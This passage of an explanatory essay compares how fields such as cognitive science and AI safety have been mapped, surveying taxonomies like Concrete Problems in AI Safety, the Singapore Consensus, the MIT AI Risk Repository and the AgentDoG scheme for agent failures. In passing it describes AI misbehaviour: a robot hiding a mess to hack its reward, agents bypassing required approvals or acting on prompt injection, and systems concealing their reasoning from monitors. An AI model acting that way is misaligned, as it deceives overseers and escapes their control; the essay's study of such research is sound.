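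| Came later | Cognitive Science Society (1979), Sloan's grants to universities, cognitive neuroscience | Launch of the geosphere-biosphere programme (1990), more complete models |

Cognitive science already had money, a name and a journal before the committee drew the hexagon. The journal's founders came from psychology and artificial intelligence, and they would probably have founded a society anyway. The foundation was considering an investment in artificial intelligence until Miller argued for six disciplines, so his list seems to have influenced who received its money. But he made that argument in 1977, before the drawing existed. The hexagon then presented his list in a form that was easy to remember.

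In Earth system science, the international programme dates from the same year as the diagram, so the diagram is unlikely to have caused it. Both arose from the same worries about ozone and climate. Scientists had been measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1958, and James Lovelock had argued since 1972 that living things regulate the global environment. NASA would almost certainly have wanted its satellites without the diagram. The diagram could still have influenced how scientists planned their projects between 1986 and the programme's formal launch in 1990.

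An analyst can also look for features that a field copied from its map when it could easily have done otherwise. The hexagon's six disciplines are a good candidate, because Miller thought the division awkward. Gentner and Coltheart both quote the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, which still defined cognitive science by the same six, with artificial intelligence in place of computer science. The list has lasted in definitions even though anthropologists account for only 1% of affiliations in the main journal. The hexagon may therefore have influenced how people describe cognitive science more than who does it. The field did not come to resemble the hexagon more closely, so the hexagon was not performative in the strong sense.

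The equivalent feature of the Bretherton diagram is its single box for people, and climate models still treat people mostly as an outside influence. But the modellers may not have copied this from the diagram. They were natural scientists who had equations for winds and ocean currents but none for politics, and NASA's committee may have put people in one box for the same reason.

Earth system science did come to resemble its diagram in other ways, as researchers connected climate models to chemistry and biology. This resemblance is also weak evidence of influence. Carbon moves between forests and the air, so scientists who had never seen the diagram would eventually have had to include that connection to make their models work. Minutes and draft proposals from the late 1980s would be better evidence, especially if planners changed their list of projects after seeing the diagram.

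## AI safety: the maps the field has made so far

AI safety researchers have made lists, trees and databases for different purposes, but the field has no founding diagram like the hexagon or the Bretherton diagram. Researchers also disagree about what belongs to the field. The best-known early list, published in 2016, contains five research problems.

### Five ways for a cleaning robot to cause an accident

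Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) to give machine learning researchers problems that were ready for experiments. Much of the public discussion at the time was about superintelligent machines, and they thought such discussion could become needlessly speculative.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" limits its list of problems to accidents, meaning unintended harm from poorly designed systems, and divides them by where in the process something went wrong. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot. The robot's designers give it an objective, such as a formula that rewards it for a tidy room, and it learns to score well.

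| What went wrong | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The objective was wrong | Negative side effects | The robot knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster |
| The objective was wrong | Reward hacking | The robot covers a mess so that it can't see it |
| Checking the objective was too expensive to do often | Scalable oversight | The robot must treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper without always asking whose it is |
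| The learning process went wrong | Safe exploration | The robot tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| The learning process went wrong | Distributional shift | The robot uses its office habits on a factory floor |

The list follows a single principle of division, which is unusual among maps of AI safety. But someone has to find out what caused an accident before they can classify it. If a robot breaks a vase, the designer may have left vases out of the objective, people may have checked the robot's work too rarely, or the robot may never have met a vase in training.

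The five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" do not include deliberate misuse. Amodei and colleagues supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but left it out as a different kind of problem. The five do not include interpretability either, though it is now the largest area in counts of safety papers.

Other researchers soon used the list. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) provided simple simulated environments for testing AI systems on every problem except scalable oversight. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) used all five as its framework for studying programs that evolve by variation and selection. A 2022 survey, described in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), expanded the scope to include monitoring and effects on wider systems.

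Two recent studies show that the five problems have since fared differently as research categories. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) sorted conference papers into 19 kinds of safety research, and *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) sorted papers by the risks they address.

- Scalable oversight kept its name. It is one of Silva and Oduro's 19 kinds, with 113 papers.
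- Distributional shift is now usually part of robustness. Researchers in AI ethics study it too, because a system that was fair on its training data may be unfair elsewhere.
- Safe exploration is still a main risk category for Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, mostly in work on systems that learn by trial and error.
- Reward hacking became an example within larger categories. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh put it under a lack of control over AI systems.
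- Side effects produced a series of papers, such as *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), but seldom appear as a heading now.

Silva and Oduro include no class for side effects, reward hacking or safe exploration. The 2016 list named causes of accidents, whereas many newer categories name methods, such as "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its faults) and "alignment training". A paper on reward hacking could now fall under either category, so the missing classes don't mean that these problems have been solved.

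### The Singapore Consensus and its revision

*The Singapore Consensus* had a more diplomatic purpose. More than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for safety research. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) divides these by stage:

1. Risk assessment covers ways to measure how likely and how severe a harm is.
2. Development covers ways to specify, build and verify a trustworthy system.
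3. Control covers monitoring a system after it has been built, and intervening when necessary.

The authors excluded policy research and focused on general-purpose AI, such as language models. In their glossary, they explain how they use each term without claiming that their definitions are better than anyone else's, which made it easier for people with different definitions to sign.

The stages overlap, as a Venn diagram in the paper shows. Suppose a company puts a filter in front of a language model to block questions about biological weapons. The filter is a control if the "system" is only the language model, but building it is part of development if the system includes the filter. (The diagram's caption gives different area numbers for this example, apparently by mistake.) A scope note defining where a system ends could settle such cases.

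A second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The main changes were:

- Societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and respond to failures and misuse, moved out of control and became a fourth area. The authors explained that growing numbers of incidents had shown prevention was not enough.
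- Monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem moved to the new area as well.
- Risk assessment went from seven headings to five. Dangerous capabilities and the science of measurement lost their separate headings.
- Control gained a heading for highly capable AI systems.
- A companion report set out ten principles for managing AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision.
- A new index arranged the research priorities under seven policy areas, including child safety, cyber misuse and mental health.

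The index works like a second facet. An official concerned with cyber misuse can look up that heading and find relevant research under risk assessment, development and societal resilience, without knowing the stages first.

The 2026 edition reuses some of the 2025 section numbers for different topics, a practice Dewey's editors learned to avoid. Section 3.2 covered monitoring of the AI ecosystem in the 2025 edition but covers control of highly capable systems in the 2026 edition. Anyone who labels a project "3.2" therefore needs to add the year.

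### A tree that its makers expect to replace

The Shallow Review of technical AI safety is an annual guide to who is working on what. According to its *Methodology*, the 2025 edition has about 800 links to papers and posts, up from about 300 in 2024, sorted into roughly 70 research agendas.

An agenda can be a group of projects with similar methods, similar aims or the same leaders and collaborators. This definition allows three principles of division at once, so the compilers let a paper or person appear in several places. Agendas also vary in how organised they are, from a coherent programme at Anthropic on the circuits inside models to "iterative alignment", which is enormous and has no leader.

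In 2024 the top level of the classification separated control from understanding. In 2025 it separated black-box research, which observes and trains a model from outside, from white-box research, which uses the model's internal workings. But it also had a section for evaluations, because there were so many of them, and another for laboratories. The top level therefore mixed types of access, work and organisation. This would be a serious fault in a scheme for counting papers, but it matters less to a newcomer who wants to know what a laboratory has been doing.

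The compilers also tried grouping the papers with software, but found the results poor. After a language model filtered the links, they classified them by hand and asked about 50 safety researchers to check the parts they knew best. They expect to adapt the tree again in later years.

The review doesn't cover misuse, policy, strategy or AI rights. It also lacks some early, hard-to-describe technical research, which the compilers wanted to include, but they admit that they mostly found work on problems clear enough to write a paper about. They keep a list of active organisations that published nothing that year and a "graveyard" of agendas known to be inactive, so a reader can tell a quiet project from one that has ended.

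### The AI Risk Repository and its three facets

Other maps classify risks instead of research. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected lists of AI risks because people were using the same words for different things. "Privacy", for example, could mean a model leaking its training data or a government watching its citizens. Their database, run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), now has 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks.

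They classify each risk in two ways. A domain scheme sorts risks by their effects into seven domains and 24 subdomains, such as "Environmental harm". A causal scheme has three facets:

| Facet | Values |
|---|---|
| Entity: whose action caused the risk | Human, AI, other |
| Intent: whether the outcome was expected | Intentional, unintentional, other |
| Timing: when the risk occurs | Before deployment, after deployment, other |

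The nine terms, in three sets of three, give 27 combinations. A criminal using a chatbot to write scam emails would be classified as human, intentional and after deployment. A medical system unexpectedly giving a patient bad advice would be classified as AI, unintentional and after deployment.

Slattery and colleagues could apply the causal scheme to 1,480 of the risks, or 86%. Of the rest, 136 had too little information and 87 did not fit their definition of a risk. For example, one framework listed "Governance - Regulation" without explaining how regulation was a danger.

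Even among the classified risks, 21% have "other" as their entity. This value covers both risks that arise from people and AI systems interacting and risks whose cause the original authors left unclear. The International Classification of Diseases separates such cases into "other" and "unspecified". Separating the 21% in the same way would show whether most come from interaction, in which case the facet needs a new value, or are unclear, in which case the people who write risk frameworks should be more precise.

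The database can also reveal gaps in what people write about. Only 3% of the frameworks mention AI welfare, and 7% mention risks from several AI systems interacting. But these percentages measure how many frameworks include a risk, not how likely or serious it is, and a risk that nobody has described can't appear in the database.

The domain scheme is also numbered inconsistently. In the published article, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud, but the two numbers are swapped on the project's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*. If a company recorded only "4.2" in its risk register, a reader could confuse fraud with cyberattacks and weapons.

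A list of risks is an awkward guide to research, because one method may reduce several risks. Some of the same team therefore made a separate map of remedies. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, extracted 831 measures from 13 documents and tried five principles for grouping them:

- the stage of risk management
- the stage in the AI system's life
- the person or organisation responsible
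- the risk addressed
- whether the measure targets the technology or human behaviour

A combination of the second and fifth fit the most measures. After three rounds of revision, the team had four categories and 23 subcategories, with only 16 measures left over. They also found that "red teaming" referred to different actions by different people, so measures with the same name did not always belong together.

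This is a sensible way to choose one, but it favours whichever principle makes the existing documents easiest to sort. A regulator who wants to know who must act would still prefer to group measures by the person responsible.

### Writing a definition in order to count papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory wanted to count AI safety research but found no journal, repository category or accepted standard that marked out the field. So it wrote its own definition, which counts research as safety research if it helps AI systems perform their intended functions "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions.

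Turning that sentence into numbers took several steps:

1. Staff used a draft definition to label articles as safety research or not, then revised the definition and repeated the exercise.
2. They wrote simple rules that predicted the labels, based on keywords and features such as the year of publication. They kept only rules that were right at least 74% of the time when they marked an article as safety research.
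3. They used the rules together to label a much larger set of articles.
4. They trained a program on these labels and ran it on the English-language AI articles in their database.

The definition came with detailed rules about scope. For example, a paper arguing that one ethical theory is better than another would probably not count, but a method for making an AI system follow an ethical theory would. Most research on protecting privacy does not count, and policy papers are less likely to count than technical ones.

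ETO also excludes research agendas, so *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would probably not count as AI safety research, although it did as much as any paper to define the field. The exclusion is reasonable for measuring technical results, but it would mislead a historian. ETO asks readers to treat its figures as estimates, since informed people could draw the boundary elsewhere.

### Counting papers under the prevailing definition

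Silva and Oduro deliberately used a narrower definition, counting research on understanding, aligning or securing highly capable AI systems against misuse, loss of human control and catastrophe. Leading AI companies use much the same definition in the frameworks that set out when they will add safeguards or stop developing a model. Most of these frameworks focus on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and do not include racial discrimination as a trigger for action. Silva and Oduro think this omission is wrong, and wanted to know whether published research had the same gap.

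The study analysed 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. A language model read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to one class: safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. The model then read the safety and ethics candidates again and dropped those in which safety or ethics was only a side issue. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

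Safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers, and overtook ethics papers in 2025. Interpretability (761 papers), red-teaming (422) and alignment training (398) made up 72% of the safety papers over the period. Only 28 papers were mainly about control, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks, although public arguments for the field usually cite such dangers.

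The two classes also differed in what they discussed:

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Used automated measurements | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Studied people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Mentioned harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

Eight of the safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Across both classes, 254 papers focused on race. Only three of them described racial harm in safety terms, even though some found that safety measures had caused the harm. Filters for toxic language, for example, could disadvantage speakers of African American English.

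Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definitions produced part of this result. They classified papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless the authors treated bias mainly as a safety problem. To avoid this problem, they used three measures that they considered independent of the labels. Two of them are independent, namely the words authors used for racial harm and the conferences that published the work. The third, the number of safety papers that mention race, is less independent because most papers on bias had already been classified as ethics.

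The study was also limited because the model used only titles and abstracts. A second model agreed with it on which papers to keep 85% of the time, but agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance (κ = 0.46). One author then checked 131 labels on which the two models disagreed and chose the original model's label in 96 cases. The study left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that safety researchers often present new work in preprints and blogs, so the count of 28 papers on catastrophic dangers is probably much too low.

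The growth in safety papers is too large for these errors to explain. The sizes of the classes are less certain, because they depend on rules like these:

| Subject | ETO | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|
| Social bias in a language model | Safety | Usually ethics |
| Robustness of a narrow image-recognition model | Safety | Reliability |
| Training methods that protect privacy | Mostly excluded | Ethics |
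| Explanations for people affected by a decision | Safety | Ethics |

### Three borders between safety and ethics

AI ethics researchers have often worried that talk of future catastrophe draws money and attention away from present harms. Some safety researchers reply that demands for justice are hard to turn into engineering. Three recent studies measured the divide between ethics and safety, and each defined the boundary differently.

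| Study | What decided a paper's side | Safety | Ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* | Keywords | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Where the paper came from | 1,780 | 1,770 | – |
| Silva and Oduro | Main focus, under written definitions | 2,182 | 4,226 | – |

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied who writes papers together in the two fields. They found papers using lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model remove irrelevant ones. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. A few people provided most of the links between the fields, and when the researchers removed the 400 best-connected authors, the figure rose to 90.7%.

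The separation looks less sharp for individuals. Just over half of these authors had work that matched keywords from both lists. Some may work in both fields, while others may have used a single keyword from the other field's list.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took their ethics papers from two conferences and most of their safety papers from the websites of research organisations and individual researchers. The two totals are nearly equal because of this collection method, so they don't measure the fields' relative size. One author then read the abstracts in random order and recorded the risks each paper addressed.

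They found that some subjects belonged almost entirely to one side. Ethics researchers wrote about the environment, algorithms that manage workers, and how people can appeal against automated decisions. Safety researchers wrote about AI systems that improve themselves or conceal their reasoning. But both sides worked on opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. The two sides' abstracts have also become more similar in wording over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may account for some of this, by making all scientific prose more uniform.

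These findings are compatible with Roytburg and Miller's, since two groups can study the same problem without working together. A map that puts interpretability under safety and explanations under ethics would hide a subject the two groups share. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the groups start cooperating on such shared problems.

### Have the maps steered the field?

The best evidence that a map influenced research comes from the 2016 list. Amodei and colleagues wrote that safe exploration and distributional shift already had sizable literatures, but that side effects had received little study. *AI Safety Gridworlds* credits the list for the problem of side effects, but cites older sources for the other two. By 2020, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* cited four other works with side effects in their titles. The list seems to have helped turn a neglected problem into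 a recognised topic. It may also have given a name to work that would have happened anyway, since a few researchers had already discussed "low impact" agents.

The evidence about funders is weaker. The 2026 Singapore Consensus is meant to inform research funding and includes a policy index partly for that purpose, but this shows only intent. The Shallow Review lists calls for proposals from Coefficient Giving and the UK's Alignment Project among other maps of the field. A call organised by research area works as a map because it shows applicants which kinds of project a funder will consider. But the resemblance shows only that funders and mapmakers use similar categories, not that a map changed who received money.

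Funders could also influence the maps. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute, which runs the Alignment Project, contributed to both editions of *The Singapore Consensus*. The 2025 edition also drew on 13 other frameworks, including the institute's research priorities.

Maps also borrow from one another. The 2025 map used the MIT repository, and Silva and Oduro adapted their kinds of safety research partly from *The Singapore Consensus* and partly from an Anthropic agenda. Categories shared by several maps are therefore not independent evidence that the field naturally divides that way.

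Silva and Oduro suspect that company frameworks steer research by determining which tests get built, and so what researchers can fund and publish. Their own count gives this only limited support, because a strong effect on conference papers would probably have produced more than 28 papers on control, deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risks. Companies may have steered work published elsewhere, which this study could not detect.

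Conference categories also differ from the maps. ICLR groups safety with fairness and privacy and keeps interpretability separate, whereas Silva and Oduro do nearly the opposite.

Funders could provide better evidence by publishing the number of applications in each area before and after they add it to a call. They would also need to check whether applicants had changed their research or, as many chemists did with nanotechnology, only its description. Fellowship programmes that sort newcomers into research tracks could choose by lottery when a track has more good applicants than places. A few years later, they could check whether those who got in were more likely to be working on the track's subject than those who did not.

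## A worked example: building a faceted map of AI safety

Many people who map a field start sorting before deciding what the map is for. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, examined 73 papers that proposed new classifications in information systems, computing and business. They judged that 24 relied on little more than intuition. They therefore set out a step-by-step method, which *Taxonomy Research in Information Systems* (2019) calls the first in their discipline.

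The map below illustrates that method with six papers, far too few for a guide to AI safety.

### The method

Nickerson and colleagues define a taxonomy T as a set of dimensions {D₁, D₂, …, Dₙ}, which are the same as facets. Each facet has at least two values, and every item has exactly one value in each facet. This is stricter than PhySH, where a physics paper can have several concepts from the same facet.

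A mapmaker who uses the method works through five stages:

1. Decide who will use the map and for what. This determines the "meta-characteristic", a general property from which every facet must follow.
2. Set the conditions for stopping.
3. Choose whether to begin with examples or with concepts. Examples are better for someone who has plenty of data but doesn't know the field well, and concepts for someone in the opposite position.
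4. When starting from examples, note how they differ and group the differences into facets. When starting from concepts, propose a facet and check that real items have its values.
5. Check the stopping conditions and, if the map does not meet them, go back to stage 3.

The meta-characteristic keeps out facts that are true but irrelevant. For example, a classification of computers for people who care about processing power would include memory, while one for people who care about ease of use would include the screen interface.

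Nickerson and colleagues list eight objective conditions for stopping. For example, the mapmaker should have examined a representative sample, every value should have at least one item, and the last round should not have added, merged or split anything. They also list five conditions that require judgement: whether the map is concise, distinguishes items well enough, covers the subject, can grow, and helps to explain what it classifies.

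### Six papers in a tree

Suppose the user is a funder who wants to know which safety problems researchers have studied, and how. The meta-characteristic is then how a paper helps people understand or reduce harm from AI. An author's country doesn't follow from this, so it is not a facet.

The six papers are:

- *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), in which Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue about what the field should include
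- *Whose Safety?* (2026), in which Silva and Oduro classify conference papers and look for discussion of racial harm
- *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), which organises research on the security of AI agents that use tools and have a lasting memory
- *ATBench*, in which Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) test whether models can recognise unsafe behaviour in 1,000 simulated records of agents at work
- *OpenClawBench* (2026), which labels what went wrong in records of real agent runs
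- *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), which trains small models to watch agents for unsafe behaviour

A simple tree might have classes for the field itself, social harms, security, evaluation, training and monitoring. Each paper can have only one place.

| Paper | Place chosen | Place rejected | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What Is AI Safety?* | The field itself | None | It fits only one class |
| *Whose Safety?* | Social harms | The field itself | Its main finding is about race |
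| *Clawed and Dangerous* | Security | The field itself | It reviews research, but only on security |
| *ATBench* | Evaluation | Monitoring | Its main product is a test, although monitors take the test |
| *OpenClawBench* | Evaluation | Outside the map, as reliability research | The faults it records could cause harm |
| *AgentDoG 1.5* | Monitoring | Training | Its models mainly watch agents, but they also help to train them |

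Five of the six choices could have been different. A funder who looks under "monitoring" will find *AgentDoG 1.5* but miss *ATBench*, the test that measures how well AgentDoG's models work.

The tree also mixes principles of division, since social harm is a problem and training is a method. Dividing only by problem would make the tree more consistent, but then a funder looking for all the benchmarks would have to search every branch.

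### The same papers with four facets

The mapmaker could start from three of the papers: *What Is AI Safety?*, *ATBench* and *AgentDoG 1.5*. They differ in the problem they address, their method and the system they study, which gives three facets. A second round adds the other three papers and several new values for the facets. It also reveals a fault in the scheme, which describes *ATBench* and *OpenClawBench* identically although one uses simulated records and the other real ones.

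The third round therefore starts from a concept, the type of evidence a paper offers. *Clawed and Dangerous* classifies earlier research partly on this basis, and a funder would also want to know what type of evidence each paper offers. Adding type of evidence as a fourth facet separates the two benchmarks.

| Paper | Problem addressed | Method | System studied | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
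| *What Is AI Safety?* | Boundaries of the field | Conceptual analysis | AI in general | Argument |
| *Whose Safety?* | Harm to social groups | Document analysis | AI in general | Publications |
| *Clawed and Dangerous* | Attacks on AI systems | Document analysis | AI agents | Publications |
| *ATBench* | Unsafe actions | Benchmark | AI agents | Simulated runs |
| *OpenClawBench* | Unsafe actions | Benchmark | AI agents | Real runs |
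| *AgentDoG 1.5* | Unsafe actions | Training | Monitoring models | Simulated runs |

Some of these values need scope notes because two sensible people could apply them differently:

- **Attacks on AI systems:** Use this when a paper presents its subject as security. If it covers both attackers and the system's own mistakes, use "unsafe actions".
- **Unsafe actions:** Include faults that could cause harm, even if none followed.
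- **Harm to social groups:** Use this whether the authors call their subject safety, ethics or fairness.
- **AI agents:** For a benchmark, choose the system whose behaviour appears in the records, even if the paper scores other models on them.
- **Simulated runs:** Use this if a program invented the user, the tools or their results.

The fourth note settles how to classify *ATBench*. The benchmark contains records of agents, but its scores measure the models that judge those records, so a coder could reasonably have chosen "monitoring models". With facets, coders must still make this choice, but it affects only one of the paper's four labels.

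A seventh paper, *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, shows that the map is unfinished. The paper covers measures against many kinds of risk, so none of the values for "problem addressed" fits. The mapmaker would have to add "several risks", and any addition requires another round. The map also lacks a paper mainly about interpretability, the largest area in the conference counts.

A usable map would need a random sample of perhaps several hundred papers and a full round of classification in which the scheme did not change. In practice, people may settle for less. According to the American Physical Society's *About PhySH*, editors worked on the physics scheme for several years and released it to the public once the pace of change had slowed enough.

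### Testing the map with two coders

The person who wrote the scope notes is a poor judge of whether they are clear. A better test is to have two other people label the same papers independently.

Suppose that they label 100 papers by problem and agree on 70. Some of this agreement could be luck. If each coder calls 40% of the papers "unsafe actions", 30% "attacks", 20% "harm to social groups" and 10% "boundaries of the field", then labels assigned at random in these proportions would match

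0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30, or 30% of the time.

The formula for Cohen's kappa, which Perlis used for the NIMH grants, then gives

κ = (0.70 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.40 / 0.70 ≈ 0.57.

The coders achieved 57% of the agreement possible beyond chance. This is "moderate" on the scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch, but "weak" on McHugh's stricter scale, described in *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*. With a sample of only 100 papers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 70%, so another sample could easily be rated differently on either scale.

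The coders' 30 disagreements are more useful to the mapmaker than the score. If 24 of them were between "attacks" and "unsafe actions", merging the two values would raise agreement to 94% and chance agreement to 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54%, so kappa would rise to 0.87. But the coders would not understand the papers any better, and the funder would lose a distinction that might matter. It would be better to rewrite the scope note and test it on new papers before merging the values.

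Two coders could reach a perfect kappa with wrong labels if both misread a scope note in the same way. Agreement between coders also doesn't show that the categories are worth having, as psychiatrists found with the DSM.

Published agreement scores can also depend on which cases the researchers left out. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators looked for the critical error in each of 110 records of coding agents. The researchers kept only the 86 records on which at least two annotators agreed and reported a kappa of 0.67 for those, so the hardest cases could not lower the score. *AURA-Eval* (2026) dropped only 8 of 251 items, four of them because more than one label was defensible. A mapmaker should report agreement on all the papers, before removing any, because the difficult ones show where the map needs work.

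Cohen's kappa is also designed for two coders who each choose one value per facet. If the map allowed several values, as PhySH does, the mapmaker would need an extended version such as the one in *Measuring agreement among several raters*.

### Watching the leftover papers

A map that works well today can stop fitting the field, and a rising share of papers in residual values such as "other" is an early warning. Suppose "other" contains 5 of 100 papers one year and 18 of 120 the next. Its share has tripled, from 5% to 15%. If 12 of the 18 papers are about the same new problem, that problem probably needs its own value.

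The mapmaker should watch vague values as well as those named "other". In the example, two of the six papers have the value "AI in general", and a funder can learn very little from it.

Recording why a paper is left over also helps, as the ICD does by separating "unspecified" from "other". *OpenClawBench* keeps a separate group of cases where the evidence was ambiguous or no category fitted, for use in later changes to its categories. Someone should read these cases as well as count them, because an important new problem may start with only a few cases, as AIDS did.

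### AgentDoG's three facets

*ATBench* and *AgentDoG 1.5* use the same faceted scheme to classify what goes wrong when an AI agent behaves unsafely. Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind it in *AgentDoG*. They do not cite Nickerson and colleagues, and the scheme's designers worked mainly from concepts, but the scheme fits the same definition.

Liu and colleagues objected to flat lists that treat "prompt injection" and "unauthorised access" as alternatives. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that an agent will read, so it describes where a risk comes from. An agent can suffer a prompt injection and, as a result, gain unauthorised access to something. The scheme therefore asks three questions about each case:

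- **Risk source:** where did the danger come from? There are 8 values, including a malicious user, a corrupted tool and the agent's own faulty reasoning.
- **Failure mode:** what did the agent do wrong? There are 14 values, such as acting without confirmation.
- **Real-world harm:** what was the consequence? There are 10 values, such as financial harm.

These 32 terms can form 8 × 14 × 10 = 1,120 combinations. In one of *ATBench*'s examples, a user asks an agent to pay $150 to a supplier. A tool returns account details in the name of a different company, and the agent sends the money anyway. The labels are "corrupted tool feedback", "failure to validate tool outputs" and "financial and economic harm".

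Each case gets one label per facet. When several labels seem to fit, annotators choose the earliest cause, the dominant mistake and the main consequence. Li and colleagues tested the scheme by asking three graduate students with experience in agent safety to label 50 unsafe cases. The table shows how often their labels matched the final ones, and how two AI models did on the full set.

| Facet | Students | GPT-5.4 | AgentDoG 1.5 (4 billion parameters) |
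|---|---|---|---|
| Risk source | 84.7% | 33.6% | 75.2% |
| Failure mode | 67.3% | 13.5% | 27.5% |
| Real-world harm | 84.7% | 30.2% | 62.9% |

Failure mode is the weakest facet for everyone. It has the most values, and Li and colleagues accept that some of them are close in meaning. For example, an agent that pays the wrong company could be classified as failing to check a tool's output or as acting without confirmation. An overall score would have hidden this weakness, so each facet is worth testing separately.

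The boundaries between facets can be unclear too. *AgentDoG* calls unauthorised access a consequence in its introduction and a kind of behaviour a page later. One value in the harm facet, "functional and opportunity harm", is also partly a catch-all because it includes poor performance that no other harm category covers.

The scheme has already had to expand to cover two newer kinds of agent. *AgentDoG 1.5* keeps the three facets but adds values for OpenClaw, which works across a user's applications, and Codex, which writes and runs software. The new failure modes include bypassing a required approval, and a new harm category covers legal compliance and the ability to audit what an agent did. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) explains that extending the scheme this way let the researchers reuse their method of generating test cases.

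The researchers also broadened some existing values. For Codex, for example, "failure to validate tool outputs" includes ignoring the results of software tests. An analyst comparing old and new results could mistake the broader definition for an increase in failures unless each label comes with its version and type of agent.

### Do newcomers need a single picture?

Someone new to AI safety may find four lists of terms less helpful than one drawing with a few branches. Nickerson and colleagues warn that too many facets can be hard to take in, and suggest a possible limit of about seven, based on George Miller's work on memory. They leave the question of how much users can handle to later research.

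A mapmaker can give newcomers a single picture without storing the papers in a tree. The six papers above could appear on one page, grouped under their four problems with the method beside each title, and an experienced reader could regroup the same records by method. *Clawed and Dangerous* fits six facets into one drawing with three layers. The top layer shows what went wrong, the middle shows when and where it happened and what was at risk, and the bottom shows the response and the evidence for it.

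Someone still has to choose which facet newcomers see first, and many will never look at the others. That default could influence how they think about the field almost as much as a tree would. But changing the default later would take minutes, because nobody would have to reclassify the papers.

*ATBench* shows that students can apply three facets fairly consistently, but those students already knew the subject. A direct test would randomly assign newcomers to use either a tree or a faceted map. Researchers could ask both groups to find papers on a topic and, a week later, to describe the field from memory. If the group with the tree described the field better, an introductory course should probably use a tree.

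### Does language-model search make categories unnecessary?

A researcher can now describe a topic in ordinary language and ask a model to find relevant papers. The model can recognise synonyms and subjects that no editor has listed. For finding papers, this removes much of the need for a detailed scheme.

Counting is different, because the answer depends on where someone draws the boundary. If two funders ask a model how many papers there are on "agent safety", one may intend to include ordinary software faults and the other may not. To get comparable numbers, they need to write down one definition and keep it the same from year to year, and a definition used this way is a category even if a model applies it.

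GPT-5.4's low scores don't justify keeping categories fixed. Stronger models have appeared since, and *AgentDoG 1.5* did much better on all three facets with a small model trained for the task. Models may soon apply such schemes as well as people do, which would make categories easier to use and revise because a model could relabel the old papers, as one did for physics.

Models can also help to write the categories. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) used models to list the ways that agents fail. Four models then labelled a few cases and discussed their disagreements. If the average kappa was below 0.75, the system merged, added or renamed categories and tried again, for up to five rounds. This process is close to the one Nickerson and colleagues recommend, but much faster.

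The result is still a list of categories. The models' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the models discussed the cases and shared a growing set of rules and examples, whereas the two coders above worked separately. Merging categories to reach a target can also erase distinctions that users need, so people should check the merged categories against the purpose they set at the start.

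Language-model search strengthens the case for a small scheme. A funder could use the four facets and their few broad values to count papers and divide money, and use search to find papers on narrower topics.
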